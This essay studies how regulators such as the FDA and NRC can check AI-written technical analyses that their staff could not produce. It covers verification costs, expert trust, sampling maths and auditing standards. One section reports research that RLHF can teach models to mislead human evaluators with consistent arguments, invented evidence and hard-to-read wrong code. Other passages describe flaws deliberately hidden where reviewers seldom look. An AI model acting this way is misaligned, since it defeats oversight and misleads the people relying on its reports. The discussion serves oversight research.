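# Judging AI output when no staff member can perform the task unaided

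## The problem: approving work that nobody on the staff could do

Regulators, courts and other public bodies base many decisions on technical analyses, such as a review of clinical trial data, a calculation of what happens in a reactor when a pump fails, or a report on the cause of a fire. Until recently, people wrote these analyses, and the public body employed or could hire others able to do the same work. AI systems now write some of them. As these systems improve, a public body may have to approve or refuse an analysis that nobody on its staff could have written, and it will need a way to tell whether the analysis is good.

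AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for research on the general form of this problem, which is how to supervise a system that outperforms its overseer at the task. The problem is older than AI. For example, judges rule on the decisions of expert agencies, and ministers approve bridges they could not design.

Unaided performance means producing the analysis without AI help, to the standard the decision needs. A toxicologist who could sketch a rough assessment, but not one that would support a licence, cannot perform the licence assessment unaided. The system is the AI that produced the output, and the reviewer is the staff member who must decide whether to accept it.

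A reviewer can err by approving a wrong output (false acceptance) or refusing a correct one (false rejection). False acceptance may put a harmful drug on sale, while false rejection may keep a useful drug from patients or make staff redo sound work. A check has to do reasonably well on both, because a reviewer can avoid either error entirely by refusing everything or approving everything. Overall accuracy can be high even when a check fails on one of them. If 95 of every 100 outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them unread is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the five errors.

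### An illustrative review with 400 claims

Suppose a safety regulator receives an AI-written safety review of a chemical plant. The review makes 400 claims and concludes that the plant may operate. Some claims are factual (a valve passed its test in March), some are results of calculations (the main vessel reaches a certain peak pressure), and some are judgements (two particular failures are unlikely to happen together). Nobody at the regulator could have written the review unaided, though staff can check many of the claims individually. The generator–verifier gap, which is how much easier a claim is to check than to produce, varies from claim to claim.

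Suppose a proper check of one claim takes three hours. Checking all 400 claims would then take one person 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. The staff have three weeks, which is enough to check 40 claims.

Some claims matter more than others. A decisive claim is one that, if false, would change the conclusion of the analysis. A wrong date for the valve test may change nothing, while a wrong pressure limit may mean that the plant should stay shut. The illustrative review does not mark its decisive claims, and a reviewer who could not have written it may not be able to identify them.

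### Three situations that look the same on paper

When a reviewer approves an analysis they could not have produced, the file contains their name and the date, but not why they could not have done the work themselves. That reason determines which checks are still possible.

Some organizations have never had staff who could do the work they must approve. A small water authority that receives a computer model of groundwater contamination has probably never employed anyone who could build one. Its staff have no earlier models of their own to compare it with, and more time to review it would not help them much. They need outside expertise or a way to check the model that does not require expertise.

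An organization that once had the ability and lost it has an advantage over one that never had it, because it holds old files that its own experts decided, often with known outcomes, and may still be able to consult some of those experts. The danger is that its titles, checklists and legal authority outlast the skill, so that neither the staff nor the public notices the loss. The only sure way to detect the loss is to have staff do a case unaided from time to time and check the result.

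Staff who can do the work but lack the time can still judge any single claim to the full standard. Their difficulty is choosing what to spend their time on, and more colleagues would ease it. However, they can lose the ability to do the work if they only check AI output and stop practising.

The table sets out what each situation leaves open.

| Check | Staff never had the ability | Staff lost the ability | Staff lack only the time |
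|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check: examining a sample of claims | Claims that need no specialist skill, such as whether a cited document exists | The same, plus claims within the skills that remain | Any claim, but few of them |
| Checking in small steps | Steps simple enough for a non-specialist | The same, with old worked cases as a guide | Any step, in chosen parts of the analysis |
| Re-derivation: producing the result again by a separate route | Only through outsiders or a second system | Outsiders, former staff or a second system | Selected results, by the staff themselves |
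| Adversarial review: having an opponent attack the output | Where a non-specialist can follow the dispute | Where remaining staff can follow the dispute | Staff can settle the disputed points |
| Track record | Where outcomes become visible to anyone | Also trials of the system on old files | Also trials on new cases that staff work out in full |
| Review of method | Against outside standards | Against the body's own earlier procedures | Against the staff's working knowledge |

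The same body can be in all three situations on one file. Its statistician may have no free weeks, its metallurgist's post may be vacant, and the file may include a kind of simulation that nobody there has ever run.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may go on sale, launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. The agency meant it for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing product labels, reviewing clinical trial plans and choosing sites to inspect (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*).

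Within weeks, in July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one source said. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had not heard the specific concerns and pointed out that use of the tool was voluntary.

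The employee's complaint is about time. These staff knew how to check, and some of the errors they caught were citations of nonexistent studies, which are the easiest to catch because anyone can search for the title and fail to find it. A misrepresented study takes longer to catch because somebody has to read it. In this period, Elsa also couldn't access companies' submissions itself, so staff had to gather the material and enter it by hand. That was slow, but it meant that the person who read Elsa's summary had at least handled the documents behind it.

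The agency then expanded its use of AI on 1 December 2025 by giving employees agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with less prompting. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) lists pre-market reviews, inspections, monitoring of products already on sale and "review validation" among the uses. The last phrase appears to mean that AI now helps check reviews as well as write them.

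Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, together with HALO (Harmonized AI and Lifecycle Operations for Data), a data platform that combines more than 40 separate FDA data systems. Staff no longer have to supply the documents themselves, because Elsa answers a question by retrieving and combining material from across the agency's holdings. A reviewer of a new implant can search earlier submissions, clearances of similar devices and injury reports at once. Athni points out that a retrieval error can now spread through a whole review instead of staying within a single query. Omissions are a particular worry because a reviewer can look up the studies Elsa cites but has no citation to follow for one it failed to retrieve.

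The FDA says that human experts verify the inputs, the analysis and the use of the output at every stage, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). Officials also said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but they did not rule it out for the future. This assurance depends on the agency having enough experts with enough time to check the work. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them the next month. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House committee that over 90 per cent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

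The programme's future is uncertain. Makary has resigned, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that leadership turnover had put the pace of the agency's AI strategy in doubt. FDA (2026) explains that federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026.

### Licensing reviews at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

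The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has moved more cautiously. Its first generative AI tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI that answers questions from NRC documents, dates from August 2025. In March 2026 the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said most of its AI uses were still pilots (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026).

Three months later Sall, by then also deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews. The claim that it saved months comes from the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. In September Caroline Carusone, the new chief AI officer, sounded more tentative. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Carusone as saying that the NRC was "exploring" AI-driven efficiencies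 in licensing, rulemaking and inspections, and that AI "doesn't replace the expertise". Both statements can be true if the months came from faster searching and less paperwork, the gains Carusone stressed. Neither is evidence that AI writes the NRC's safety findings. Even so, the NRC planned for 2026 to expand its use of AI in acceptance reviews (the first check that an application is complete enough to examine), licensing and inspections, and to try out AI agents.

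Applicants may also submit AI-written material. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* describes a Department of Energy test in which a tool named Gordian wrote a 208-page licence chapter in about a day. The department acknowledged that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits, which the plant must not cross, from its operational ranges, where the plant normally runs. A sentence that confuses the two still reads well, so a reviewer without an engineering background would have little reason to question it. In the illustrative review, such an error in the pressure claim would be decisive.

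The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is short of people who would question such work. *Nuclear Power*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the NRC's net loss at about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, most of them through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. He said those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026). At the same hearing, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency would not repeat fuel tests that the Department of Energy had already done. That policy concerns human work rather than AI output, but it also requires the NRC to judge results without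 reproducing them.

No source shows that either agency has lost the ability to do its reviews unaided. Headcounts measure hours better than skill, and Athni's warning about "regulatory deskilling", the erosion of judgement in people who lean on AI for analysis, is a forecast. The evidence best fits staff who have the ability but too little time. Retirements at the NRC make it plausible that some specialisms there are closer to being lost, but the agency may not know which. GAO found that the planning tool meant to assess the NRC's workforce and identify critical gaps had been delayed several times and was still unfinished.

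### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined a version of this problem involving human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman's layperson faces two experts who disagree on a subject the layperson cannot judge. Some of what the experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can assess it, and the rest is exoteric, meaning that anyone can. The layperson has to choose reasonably between the experts using exoteric evidence, and Goldman considers five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement among experts, appraisals by other experts, interests and biases, and track record.

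The arguments themselves are of limited help to a layperson because their premises are often esoteric. Goldman says a layperson can still use them indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the layperson has some reason to prefer the first, even without understanding every exchange. But quick, smooth answers may only reflect skill in debate. This is a greater concern with language models, which produce fluent text whether or not the content is right.

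Agreement among experts seems to offer safety in numbers. Goldman's objection is the guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose that one expert asserts a claim H. A second expert's agreement adds support only if

P(second agrees | first asserts H, and H is true) > P(second agrees | first asserts H, and H is false).

A disciple agrees with the first expert whether that expert is right or wrong, so both probabilities equal 1 and a thousand disciples add no evidence. The second expert need not be wholly independent, but must be at least somewhat more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two AI systems that learned from much the same data may fail this condition on the hard items in particular. They then make correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same items, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

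Appraisals by other experts include degrees, accreditation and professional reputation. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a test result or certificate from an outside evaluator. A regulator can read a certificate without understanding the subject, but then has to decide whether the evaluator is competent.

Interests and biases are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to gather. A consultant who takes fees from the applicant has a reason to find the plant safe. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, and then counting how many of its members agree does not help. In the illustrative review, the regulator can ask, without knowing any chemistry, who ran the system, what instructions they gave it, and whether they discarded earlier drafts that reached a different conclusion.

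Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check a claim later even if they couldn't when the expert made it. For example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. This method works when outcomes come soon and are easy to see. It is much weaker for judging safety reviews of a plant whose worst accident might happen once in thousands of years, because a few years without an accident are likely whether the review was good or bad.

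Goldman's layperson has the advantage of hearing two experts who disagree, while the reviewer of the 400 claims has only one system's conclusion. The regulator has to commission any rival analysis, outside appraisal or set of test cases with known answers. Unless somebody plans for that work before the review arrives, it takes time from the same three weeks.

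## When checking is easier than doing, and when it is not

Whether three weeks is enough to review the 400 claims depends on how long each claim takes to check. The generator–verifier gap can be expressed as the hours a competent person needs to produce a claim divided by the hours needed to check it. At a ratio of 100, checking takes a hundredth of the time that producing does. At 1, the two take equally long, so the reviewer might as well do the work again. Below 1, checking takes longer than producing.

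### Factorisation, addition and diets

Factorising a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Someone who factorises 8,633 by trying the primes in order, starting with 2, needs 24 divisions to find that 89 goes in exactly and leaves 97. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. As the number gets larger, the work of finding the factors grows much faster than the work of checking them. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm in a split second that they multiply to the right number, but recovering them from that number is practically impossible. The reviewer does not need to know any number theory or how the factors were found.

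Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. The person doing the sum adds 900 columns, carrying digits from one to the next. The reviewer has no shortcut and must add the same columns again.

An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. A fluent writer can produce 50 such claims in an afternoon, while a checker may need a different source for each. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A diet recommendation is even harder to check. "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to write, but finding out whether the diet benefits people in general would take years. The checker can't tell from the text, because the answer depends on what happens to the people who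 follow the diet. A claim that a chemical plant will run for 30 years without a major leak has the same problem.

### Wei's conditions for easy checking

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the checker can rank solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. Factorisation has the first four. The diet fails at least on speed, and its results would also be noisy, because people who follow it differ in many other ways.

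Wei was writing about training AI systems, and some of the conditions matter less to a regulator. A reviewer who must approve or refuse does not need to rank outputs finely, and can use a check that takes an hour. The most important condition is that the check's results closely track the quality of the work, because otherwise the check will accept bad work and reject good work, however fast it is.

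According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI systems will tend to be most reliable on claims that reviewers can easily check and least reliable on those they can't. A reviewer who finds no errors in the dates and sums in a safety review should therefore be cautious about assuming that its reasoning is equally good.

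Wei points out that preparation can widen the gap between how hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does the same for a program. A regulator could likewise collect the plant's test records and write down its pressure limits before the review arrives.

### HAWK and AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two findings by its model Claude Mythos Preview that differed greatly in how hard they were to check. One was an attack that roughly halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message is authentic). HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000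 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, but they had already had weeks to assess the attack. Better evidence of a fast check is on NIST's public mailing list, where a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, according to a summary by the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026).

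Earlier research had made the finding easier to check. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in that lattice could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. Mythos found such a symmetry, so specialists mainly had to check one new step. Van Gent later said that only a modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

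The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code for the attack recovers a working key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on one large server. The code then signs a message with that key, and NIST's reference software checks the signature, so someone who cannot follow the mathematics can still see that the signature passes. But the demonstration doesn't cover HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use. The estimated number of operations needed to attack that version fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. The conclusion that mattered for the competition therefore rested on a proof that experts had to read.

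The other finding concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos made the best known attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run this attack from start to finish, because it requires about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the same key. Mythos found the improvement in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month, and several hundred hours of work, to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the field first, so specialists might have been faster. Even so, the ratio here was probably below 1. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls verifiability "the bottleneck" and warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real.

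An argument that rests on several assumptions can be easier to refute than to confirm, because one failed assumption is enough to refute it, while confirming it means establishing them all. In June 2026 four researchers published a different attack on HAWK, which would have been far more damaging but depended on four unproved assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes testing the attack with the help of two AI models over about two days and a few hundred prompts. One assumption failed. When Saarinen doubled the size of a toy version, a quantity tied to the number of attempts the attack needs rose about 360-fold, which pointed to much faster growth than the attack paper had claimed. Saarinen published the refutation ten days after that paper appeared.

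### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Many people who work on AI expect checking to be generally easier than doing. This intuition often comes from the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this belief concerns only problems selected for being easy to check.

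Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, where checking is harder than doing. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In his view, the halting problem threatens only reviewers who must accept whatever they are given. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that is too obscure to judge and ask for a simpler one. Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking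 a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

Regulators can use this reply by requiring a page number for every citation, the inputs for every calculation and the grounds for every inference, and returning any review that lacks them. Research on software supports the idea that such material helps. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato find that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody has supplied. The policy would also reject some correct work, because not all correct work has an easily checkable form. A regulator that applied it strictly would have sent back the AES result, which appears to be right.

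Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the reviewer must rule out every flaw, especially if somebody is trying to hide one. Peer review looks easy because nobody expects referees to catch everything. If missing an error were punishable by death, Wentworth wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That chance may deter a contractor who submits a hundred reports and fears a fine, but it does little to reassure a regulator when a single missed error could lead to an explosion.

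They also disagreed about whether people can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. Christiano accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender must search everywhere, but expected a real flaw to be easy to confirm once another AI system had found it. As evidence, Christiano cited a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, using tricks that laypeople could recognise fairly quickly once shown them. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would not notice the flaws they could not recognise. Wentworth also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can miss a sound rebuttal. Another commenter answered that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions.

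Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between showing that one claim is wrong and showing that no decisive claim is wrong. It is often easy to confirm that a particular claim, such as claim 212, is wrong, and Christiano's examples are mostly of this type. But a regulator needs to believe that none of the decisive claims is wrong before it approves the plant, and that is much harder to establish. Finding and fixing one flaw after another does not by itself show that none remain.

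A successful check is also weaker evidence when a flaw may have been hidden deliberately. Suppose staff check the easy claims in the illustrative review and find no errors. If mistakes are accidental and fall on easy and hard claims alike, that result is some evidence about the hard claims. But if the author put a mistake where reviewers were least likely to find it, the easy claims would be correct anyway, so the result is almost no evidence about the rest. Asking for checkable work also helps less, because a careful deceiver will make the flawed passage look checkable, for example by citing a genuine test report for the wrong valve.

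### Training on human approval

A system might come to hide its errors even if nobody intends it. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Errors lower the score only if raters notice them.

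Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two small models, one for questions about a long passage and one for programming problems. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and they could see the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The team compared people's judgements of each model's output before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each task.

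Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The team measured false acceptance on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task it rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one built from general user preferences. In programming it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Evaluators were no lazier after the training, since they still used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs.

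Training changed the wrong answers in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so students relied on their own tests, and some of those programs passed them all.

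Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct. The training code had also cut the passages so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The researchers reran one version of the experiment with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task.

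Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long texts and that real raters have no time to check long documents either. The second point describes hurried raters fairly, but a reward model that never sees the source is an extreme case. The human results still show that people with a few minutes can become much worse at rejecting wrong answers when a model has learned to sound right. The experiment does not show how often normal training produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately found that, after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating, and that empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more frequent in a marketplace test. However, that study measured misleading language, not whether people approved wrong answers.

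### Judging work without being able to do it

The evaluators in these experiments were familiar with the type of task, but a regulator may have to rely on someone who has never done the work. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish two kinds of expertise that bear on whether this is reasonable. Contributory expertise is enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science (American Scientist, 2008). Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to practise it. Collins, a sociologist, acquired it through years of research among gravitational-wave physicists.

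If interactional expertise is enough to judge work, a regulator can review analyses that its staff could never write. An inspector who has never modelled a pressure vessel but has spent 15 years talking to process engineers may still know which assumptions engineers argue about and notice when a review skips one. Collins and Evans suggest that this kind of expertise is important in peer review.

A reviewer in Physics World disagreed, arguing that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass as a specialist in conversation, because the physicist has experience of mathematics, instruments and data. Collins and Evans call this "referred expertise". The AES case suggests that skills from a neighbouring field help, but slowly, since Anthropic's researchers took several hundred hours to reach a verdict. *On interactional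 expertise* objects instead that Collins stretches the category so far that it treats activists, journalists, critics and some science administrators as equals. The danger for a regulator is accepting regular attendance at meetings as evidence that someone knows the field.

Someone with interactional expertise can often expose a human impostor, who will misuse a term or miss a point that every specialist knows. A language model seldom makes these mistakes, even when its conclusion is wrong, because it has learned from a vast amount of specialist writing.

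Both kinds of expertise also depend on there being people who do the work. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, warns that AI is taking over the junior jobs in which people learn to check. If that continues, regulators will have fewer practitioners to hire or to learn from in conversation.

### Five kinds of claim in a safety review

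The three hours per claim in the illustrative review is an average. The table divides the 400 claims by kind and gives invented figures for the time a specialist would need to produce or check one claim of each kind. Checking all 400 would take 1,200 hours.

| Kind of claim | Example | Number | Hours to produce one | Hours to check one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced fact | The valve passed its test in March | 200 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
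| Calculation | The main vessel reaches a certain peak pressure | 100 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Inference | Two particular failures are unlikely to happen together | 80 | 10 | 7 | About 1.4 |
| Judgement of acceptability | The remaining risk is low enough to operate | 20 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Omission | The review never mentions flooding | Unknown | 0 | No clear limit | Close to 0 |

Sourced facts are easy to check when the review gives the document and page. As with Elsa's citations, confirming that a test report exists is quicker than confirming that it supports the claim and concerns the right valve. When the source is 300 pages long and the review gives no page number, checking a fact takes almost as much work as finding it in the first place.

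Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it, or only slightly easier, depending on the form of the answer. Cook notes that people can check a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, however it was found. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate, which a phone can use to confirm an answer that took a powerful computer to find. But these checks show only that the answer fits the equation. If the review uses the wrong equation for the vessel or the wrong temperature, the peak pressure may be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Checking the inputs and the choice of model takes up most of the three hours.

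An inference takes nearly as long to check as to make. To judge whether two failures are unlikely to happen together, the reviewer has to think of things that could cause both, such as a shared power supply or the same careless maintenance crew. The review's reasoning helps with the causes it lists, but to find any others, the reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the author.

The 400 claims do not include what the author left out. An author can leave out flooding without any effort, but the reviewer then has to think of it without any prompt from the text. As Cook says of proving that a problem has no solution, it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough. A regulator can make part of the task easier by requiring the author to give a reason for excluding any hazard on a standard list. Staff can check a sourced fact such as "We excluded flooding because the site is 40 metres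 above the river." The list does not help with hazards that nobody has put on it, which may be the most important ones for a new type of plant.

In their 120 hours, the staff could check either all 200 sourced facts (with 20 hours to spare), about 17 inferences, or 10 judgements of acceptability. A regulator that wanted to report a high number of checks would spend the time on the facts. It could then truthfully say that it had verified half of the review, even though it had not examined any inferences.

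Judgements of acceptability fail Wei's first condition, because informed people can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to accept it. Staff can check whether a judgement follows a published limit, but if there is no limit, checking the judgement takes as long as making it, because they have to weigh the matter themselves. Acceptability is also the only kind of claim here for which technical skill is not the main qualification. The regulator is legally responsible for the decision, so it has good reason to ask the system only for the estimated risk and to decide for itself what is acceptable. If it sets a limit before the review arrives, it then only has to compare the estimate with that limit.

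## Spot-checking: what a sample can and cannot show

If staff pick 40 claims because they are quick to check, the result applies only to claims of that kind. Drawing the 40 at random from all 400 avoids this. In the illustrative review, a random sample contains on average 20 sourced facts, 10 calculations, 8 inferences and 2 judgements of acceptability, and checking it takes the full 120 hours. Random sampling also helps against an author who hides errors where reviewers seldom look, provided that the regulator draws the sample after the review is final, so that the author cannot know which claims will be checked.

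### The chance of missing every error

Suppose that a fraction e of the claims is wrong. A claim drawn at random is then correct with probability 1 − e. If staff draw n claims, the probability that the sample contains no wrong claim at all is about

(1 − e)ⁿ.

To hold this probability to some level d, staff set (1 − e)ⁿ equal to d and solve for n. When e is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, which gives

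n ≈ ln(1/d) / e.

If staff accept a 5 per cent chance (d) of missing every error, ln(1/d) is about 3, so they need about 3/e checks, where e is the share of claims that are wrong. That means 60 checks if 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, and 300 if 1 per cent are. The formula does not depend on the total number of claims, so a review with 40,000 claims, 5 per cent of them wrong, would also need about 60 checks.

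The formula slightly overstates the risk for a short review because it includes samples in which staff draw the same claim twice. The table gives exact figures for a sample of 40 different claims out of 400.

| Wrong claims among the 400 | Chance of finding none, if staff recognise every error they examine | Chance of finding none, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
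| 10 | 34% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1% | 12% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 40 claims is good evidence that the review does not contain many errors. If 28 claims were wrong, staff would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time. But the sample is poor evidence against a handful of errors and almost none against a single error, which staff would miss 90 per cent of the time because they leave 90 per cent of the claims unchecked. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, they would have to check 380 claims, which would take 1,140 hours.

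The last column covers staff who examine an error without noticing it. If they recognise a share r of the errors they examine, the formula becomes (1 − re)ⁿ. A share of half may be optimistic, since evaluators in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted about 65 per cent of wrong answers after the model's training. At that rate, the regulator's staff would miss all 20 wrong claims about 49 per cent of the time. A larger sample can compensate, but if staff can never recognise a certain kind of mistake, they will miss it even if they check all 400 claims.

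Checkers can also mark correct claims as wrong. If they do so for 5 per cent of the correct claims they check, a flawless review has only a 13 per cent chance of passing 40 checks without a false alarm. Rejecting every review with even one apparent error would then mostly produce false rejections.

### How auditors choose and extrapolate

Financial auditors have worked from samples for decades. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. In one of its examples, which matches the formula, an auditor can tolerate a 5 per cent rate of departures from a company's financial controls. If the auditor finds none in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5 per cent is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be too high. According to the standard, the number of items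 in the accounts has virtually no effect on the sample size unless that number is very small.

Auditors examine every item in which a single misstatement could be large enough to matter, then sample the rest. To do this, they often divide accounts by monetary value, according to the international standard quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*. This works well in accounting because an invoice shows its amount, so even an auditor who knows little about the business can find the large ones. It is harder to apply to a safety review, where claims have no comparable figure attached.

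The regulator could still combine the two approaches. Suppose staff pick out ten calculations and four inferences that look decisive. Checking them takes 58 hours, which leaves time for about 20 claims drawn at random from the rest. If the rest contain 20 wrong claims, the chance of missing them all rises from 12 per cent to about a third. For a safety review this is probably a good trade, provided staff choose the right 14 claims.

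Only the random part of the sample supports an estimate for the claims that nobody checked. In another PCAOB example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and multiplies by 20 to project $60,000 for the whole account. The auditor then adds any errors from the items examined in full. By the same reasoning, one wrong claim in a random 40 suggests about ten in the review, so a reviewer who corrects only that claim would leave about nine uncorrected.

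An auditor needs evidence to treat an error as a one-off. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, reserves the word "anomaly" for an error that is demonstrably unrepresentative of the others. Auditors must also consider the cause. Under the PCAOB's standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader rethink than discovering a mistake. Likewise, an invented test report should worry a regulator more than a mistyped date, even if neither changes the conclusion.

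The PCAOB treats false rejection as mainly a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily show the auditor that the accounts were sound. A regulator whose staff cannot do that further work can be less sure that a false rejection will be discovered.

### Sampling claims and sampling cases

A public body that uses AI for many similar cases can sample whole cases instead of claims. If staff fully check 60 of 2,000 AI-written inspection reports and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports are wrong. That could still leave nearly 100 wrong reports. The body may tolerate this because an error in one report does not make the others wrong. It can weigh the harm from these errors against the cost of more checking.

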